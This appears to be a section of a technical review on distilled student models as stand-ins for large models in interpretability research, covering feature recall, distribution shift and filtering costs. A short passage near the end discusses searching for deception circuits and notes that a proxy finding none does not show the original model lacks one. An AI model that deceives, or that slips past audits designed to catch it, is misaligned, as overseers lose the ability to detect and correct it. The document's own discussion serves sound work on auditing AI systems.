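Two models can produce identical activations by different methods. Suppose a model has to output the larger of two numbers, a and b. Either of these formulas works, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

a + ReLU(b − a)

b + ReLU(a − b)

With a = 3 and b = 5, both formulas give 5. The ReLU unit in the first formula has the value 2, so disabling it changes the output to 3. The unit in the second has the value 0, so disabling it changes nothing. The two formulas give the same output for every pair of numbers, so comparing outputs can't reveal which one a model uses.

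The same is true of a student trained on one layer's activations. The loss depends only on the final vector, so any internal steps that produce that vector are equally good. The Gemma student has to produce in 4 layers what its teacher computes in 18, so it can't be following the teacher layer by layer. Even perfect agreement would support only the claim that the teacher, at layer 17, represents a document as about gardening. It wouldn't show which words or heads led to that representation, or what the teacher does with it afterwards.

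Training the student to match several of the teacher's layers would limit how it could compute its output. If it had to reproduce the teacher's activations at layers 5, 11 and 17, it would have to pass through the same intermediate states, though it could still compute each one from the last in a different way. Jiao and colleagues used targets of this kind to distill BERT, but they didn't test whether the student's circuits matched the teacher's.

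Copying the teacher's weights at the start probably preserves mechanisms better than any choice of loss, judging by the heads DistilGPT-2 seems to have inherited. Stanton and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers closely matched their teachers only when they started with enough of the teachers' weights. But copying isn't sufficient, since DistilGPT-2 still lost the ability to choose the right name. Matching specific heads during training helps when the circuit is already known, matching whole layers helps less, and matching only the teacher's answers helps least.

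A 40-million-parameter student of a 4-billion-parameter model can't keep much of the teacher's internal workings, because a single layer of the teacher is larger than the whole student. In circuit research, such a student is better used to search a large collection for documents in which a feature seems to be active. Researchers can then trace the circuit in the teacher on those documents.

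## Unfamiliar text, rare features and the uses a student can support

A student that matches its teacher on one kind of text may fail on another. The Gemma student's top-20 overlap fell from 60% to 32% on Pangram's data. A student can also miss rare features with little change in its average score. Whether it is good enough therefore depends on the text it will process, the features that matter, and how serious a mistake would be.

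### Why a match on familiar text may not carry over

Training pushes a student to match its teacher only on the training text, so any rule that works there gets a low loss, even if the teacher uses a different one. Suppose the teacher's gardening feature responds to passages about growing plants, while the student has learned to respond to the word "soil". If 95% of the training documents containing "soil" are about gardening, the student's rule looks accurate. In a collection of building surveys, "soil" may appear on every page even though none of them is about gardening, and every detection would then be false.

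Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues more generally that distillation constrains a student only on the signals it learns to match and the inputs it trains on, so a good score is little evidence about anything else. Wang cites a test of distilled code models on programs that had been rewritten without changing what they do. It found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

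### Simplified models that match until the input changes

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, simplified one part of each, and measured how often the simplified copy made the same prediction as the original.

Their first task used sequences of brackets, with 20 types nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The researchers trained two-layer models on 200,000 sequences. The second layer finds the matching bracket by comparing vectors of 32 numbers, and the researchers reduced these to the few dimensions that captured the most variation in 1,000 training sequences.

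With only four dimensions, the copy agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably. With eight dimensions, the copy failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Replacing each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors produced a similar gap.

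A third simplification made each position attend only to its highest-scoring match. This copy agreed with the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A stand-in can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

In a second task, four-layer models learned to predict the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model's predictions matched the original's on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was consistently higher on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

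Some changes of input caused little or no gap. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than the models had trained on. In a third task, translating instructions into commands, a new verb caused no gap and longer sequences caused only a small one.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the most strongly represented features, which are often enough for familiar cases. In the bracket models, for example, the simplified copy kept the difference between odd and even depths but lost finer distinctions. Training a student with squared error also favors the most strongly represented features.

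Friedman and colleagues kept all the original model's weights in each copy and simplified a single component. A distilled student computes everything with new weights, so its errors could be larger. But a student can train on much more varied text, and they expect that fitting their simplifications to wider data would close some of the gaps. They also compared predictions and attention patterns in very small models, not activations in a large one. Their results are a good reason to test a student on new text, but they are not enough to predict how much its agreement with the large model will fall.

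For ordinary distilled students, *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods, all of which degraded substantially when the data changed.

### When the teacher's SAE is also unreliable

Unfamiliar text can cause trouble before a student is involved, because the teacher's SAE has its own training text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found that new text changes which directions carry most of the teacher's activation. They measure the mismatch with the SAE as:

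gap = |P_new − P_dec|

P_new projects an activation onto the main directions for the new text, and P_dec projects it onto the main directions of the SAE's decoder. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra error from using the decoder's directions grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two projections. In a two-dimensional example, if the decoder has a single main direction and the new activations all lie at 15 degrees to it, projecting onto that direction loses 7% of their squared length. At 30 degrees, it loses 25%.

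To reduce the gap, Lim and colleagues rotate the decoder towards the new text's main directions and then refit it. This needs activations from the new text but no labels, and it matched or beat retraining in their tests of whether features explain the model's behaviour. They leave the encoder unchanged, so the same features fire as before, and the method can't help when those are the wrong features.

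A student with a linear output head is vulnerable to the same kind of rotation because training fitted the head's directions to familiar text. Projecting the teacher's activations for a few hundred new documents onto those directions shows how much of the variance the head can still capture.

Text can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar topics in a new way. In a toy experiment, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained SAEs on data in which concept 1 appeared with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. The SAEs failed when concepts 1 and 3 appeared together, even when training had given them the correct answers. Sparse coding succeeded. It searches for the best few directions separately for each activation. Gradient pursuit is a sparse coding method, so it may be worth trying on new mixtures of topics.

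On the positive side, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers using SAE features did better on unfamiliar images than classifiers using the original embeddings. But a student that agrees perfectly with the teacher's SAE will also reproduce the SAE's mistakes, so it is worth reading some of the new documents to check that the teacher's own features make sense.

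### Why a missing feature is weak evidence

A feature that appears in the student's output is easy to check by running the same document through the teacher. If a feature never appears, there is no particular document to check, and the student may have missed it.

If the student doesn't detect a feature anywhere in a collection of documents, how strongly this suggests that the feature is absent depends on the student's recall for it. Suppose 20 documents in the collection activate the feature in the teacher, and the student's errors are independent. If the student detects the feature in 80% of such documents, the chance that it misses all 20 is practically zero. If it detects the feature in only 5%, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the student never learned the feature, it will miss all 20.

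Measuring recall for a rare feature takes a lot of computation. If the feature is active in one document in 10,000, finding 50 examples requires running the teacher on about 500,000 documents, five times as many as the Gemma student trained on. A more practical test is to write or collect texts that should activate the feature, confirm in the teacher that they do, and try them on the student. But such texts are often more obvious than real cases, so the test will probably overestimate recall.

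Some evidence suggests that distillation improves accuracy less on rare cases. *SiNGER* (2025) distilled image models and tested the students on wildlife photographs. The students improved less on rare classes than on others, and were sometimes less accurate than a model trained without distillation. The paper attributes this to the teacher's uncertainty about those classes. A stand-in should copy that uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that students match their teachers less well on rare cases.

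Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in the context of safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research. If researchers look for "deception circuits" in a proxy model and find none, they can say only that they didn't find one in the proxy. The original model may still contain one, since matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. A proxy may also contain circuits that don't exist in the original.

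Barez and colleagues mainly have in mind SAEs and similar tools that reconstruct a model's activations, but the problem applies at least as much to a small student.

One proposed remedy is interchange intervention. Researchers run the teacher on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the corresponding swap in the student changes its output in the same way. This requires knowing which parts of the two models correspond. In a student trained on one layer, only the final output has a known counterpart in the teacher, so the test can't be used to check the student's inner workings.

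### Screening a proxy before using it

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed a test of when a small model can stand in for a large one. They wanted to find which words in a prompt lead to a model's answer. The usual methods create about 1,000 altered versions of the prompt, record the model's answers, and fit a simple model that gives each word a weight. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100, so they ran the altered prompts through a small open model instead.

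They define an explanation's fidelity as how often its simple model gives the same answer as the large model on altered prompts. Before using a small model for a task, they calculate the following for up to 50 examples:

d = fidelity of the small model's explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the large model's own explanation

The small model passes if the 99% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero. If it passes, the researchers use its explanation for a prompt only when both models give the same answer. When the answers differ, they get the explanation from the large model.

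Explanations from two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own. This figure is relative, so if GPT-4o's explanation matches its answers on 80% of altered prompts, an explanation that matches on 72% has 90% of the fidelity. On average, 98.9% of the small models that passed the test were good enough. The test was fairly cautious, accepting between 76% and 97% of the models that were good enough, depending on the task and method. The approach reduced costs by about 88%.

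These results concern the importance of input words, not activations, so they don't show that a student's features would match its teacher's. The check on each prompt isn't useful for a stand-in either, because it requires running the large model once. That is trivial compared with 1,000 runs, but a stand-in is meant to avoid running the large model.

The test for a whole task is easier to adapt. Suppose a user needs an average top-20 overlap of at least 0.5. For each of 50 documents, d is the overlap minus 0.5. If d averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its 99% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, which is entirely above zero, so the student passes. The user should fix the number of documents in advance, because checking the interval after every example, as Liu and colleagues do, gives a poor proxy more chances to pass by luck.

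A student can match the large model well on average and still fail in a way that matters. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear models that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real data less accurately than the network did, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A small model with poor accuracy may still match a large one well. According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a small model's predictions can correlate strongly with a large model's even on tasks where the small one does no better than guessing. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well students performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers.

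### What each use requires

Wang recommends deciding separately for each use what a student must preserve. For a stand-in, the main question is whether people will check its results against the teacher before relying on them.

#### Sorting and search

A student can sort documents by a contrast vector only if its scores correlate well with the teacher's on a sample of those documents. The Gemma student is probably good enough to separate AI-written from human text in collections like RAID, but other vectors and collections need their own tests.

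Comparing whole collections is easier in one way, because random errors average out. Systematic errors don't. If the student underestimates a feature in forum posts but not in news articles, the difference between the two may be an artefact. A standard technique from survey statistics corrects for this:

corrected average = student's average over all documents + average of (teacher − student) on a random sample

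If the student's scores average 4.0 over a million forum posts, and the teacher scores a random sample of 1,000 of them 0.3 higher on average than the student does, the corrected average is 4.3. This correction works even with a mediocre student, although a better one gives a more precise estimate from the same sample.

Searching by overall similarity is relatively safe, judging by how well small embedding models did in *LEAF*. Searching for a particular feature is riskier and requires testing that feature. Users can discard irrelevant results, but they won't see relevant documents that the student ranked too low.

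#### Filtering, with the teacher checking flagged documents

When the student works as a filter and the teacher checks whatever it flags, the student mainly needs high recall.

Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are relevant. As before, a full run of the teacher takes one unit of compute, a run stopped at layer 17 takes 0.53, and a run of the student takes 0.01. Running the shortened teacher on every document would take 530,000 units. The table shows three made-up settings for the student's cut-off, from strict to loose.

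| Recall | Irrelevant documents flagged | Documents sent to the teacher | Relevant documents missed | Cost in units | Cost including building the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 20,780 | 200 | 21,000 | 134,000 |
| 95% | 10% | 100,850 | 50 | 63,000 | 176,000 |
| 99% | 30% | 300,690 | 10 | 169,000 | 282,000 |

At the strictest setting, filtering takes about a twenty-fifth of the compute needed to run the teacher on everything, or a quarter if that includes building the student. Nearly all the flagged documents are false positives, so the compute needed would hardly change if 10 documents were relevant instead of 1,000.

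Checking the filter's recall can take more compute than running the filter. At 80% recall, 200 relevant documents remain among the 979,220 unflagged ones, or about one in 4,900. Running the teacher on 50,000 random unflagged documents would take 26,500 units and find about 10 of them, and recall could still be anywhere from about 69% to 89%.

A drop in recall is also hard to notice. If it fell from 80% to 50% on a new kind of text, the number of flagged documents would fall by only about 1%, from 20,780 to 20,480. The teacher would confirm 500 documents instead of 800, but a new collection with fewer relevant documents could produce the same result.

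A keyword search or a classifier based on word counts takes even less compute to run than a student. The student is worth using only if it finds more relevant documents than they do when each flags the same number.

#### Contrast vectors and steering

Researchers can use a student to choose contrast vectors to try in the teacher, and the student's errors do little harm if they test each vector there. But they usually don't need the student to calculate the vectors. Each language vector that Chen and colleagues built, for example, took only 200 runs of the large model. The student is more useful for finding examples when they are rare. Researchers can then run those examples through the teacher to calculate an exact vector.

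Testing a steering vector requires adding it to the teacher and checking how the teacher behaves, including on unfamiliar prompts. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that steering an image model with SAE features improved its accuracy on familiar kinds of images but could reduce it on others.

#### Circuits and safety audits

Circuits have to be traced in the teacher, because no comparison of outputs can justify using a student for circuit analysis. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that DistilGPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.6 on short stories, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2. You could not tell from those figures that DistilGPT-2's ability to choose the right name had collapsed.

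A safety audit often aims to show that something is absent, such as a feature linked to deception. A student supports this conclusion least well, since the feature is likely to be rare and the texts that activate it unusual. Auditors can use a student to find more documents to test on the teacher, but they shouldn't count a failure to find any as a pass.

### When to test again

A student needs a new test whenever the text changes, which may happen gradually. One way to monitor this is to run the shortened teacher on a random sample of one in every 1,000 documents and compare its results with the student's. This adds about 5% to the compute used to run the student and gives 1,000 comparisons per million documents.

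High reconstruction error from the SAE can be a warning sign, and checking it doesn't require running the teacher. *Beyond Interpretability* uses this error to decide when an image model's SAE is too unreliable for steering. However, a student's activation can be wrong even when the error is low. If the student outputs a typical gardening activation for a building survey, the SAE will reconstruct it well.

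After an update to the teacher, the student still reproduces the old version's activations. Running a few hundred documents through both versions of the teacher shows how much the activations have changed. If the change is small, the student may still be usable, but it needs testing against the new version. If the change is large, the student needs retraining on the new version's activations, although it can start from its existing weights. The SAE may also need retraining.

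A new SAE for the same teacher and layer doesn't change the activations, so earlier results for explained variance and contrast vectors still hold. Feature agreement has to be measured again because the new SAE has different directions and thresholds, but the teacher doesn't need to be rerun if someone saved its activations for the test documents. An SAE for a different layer requires a new student.
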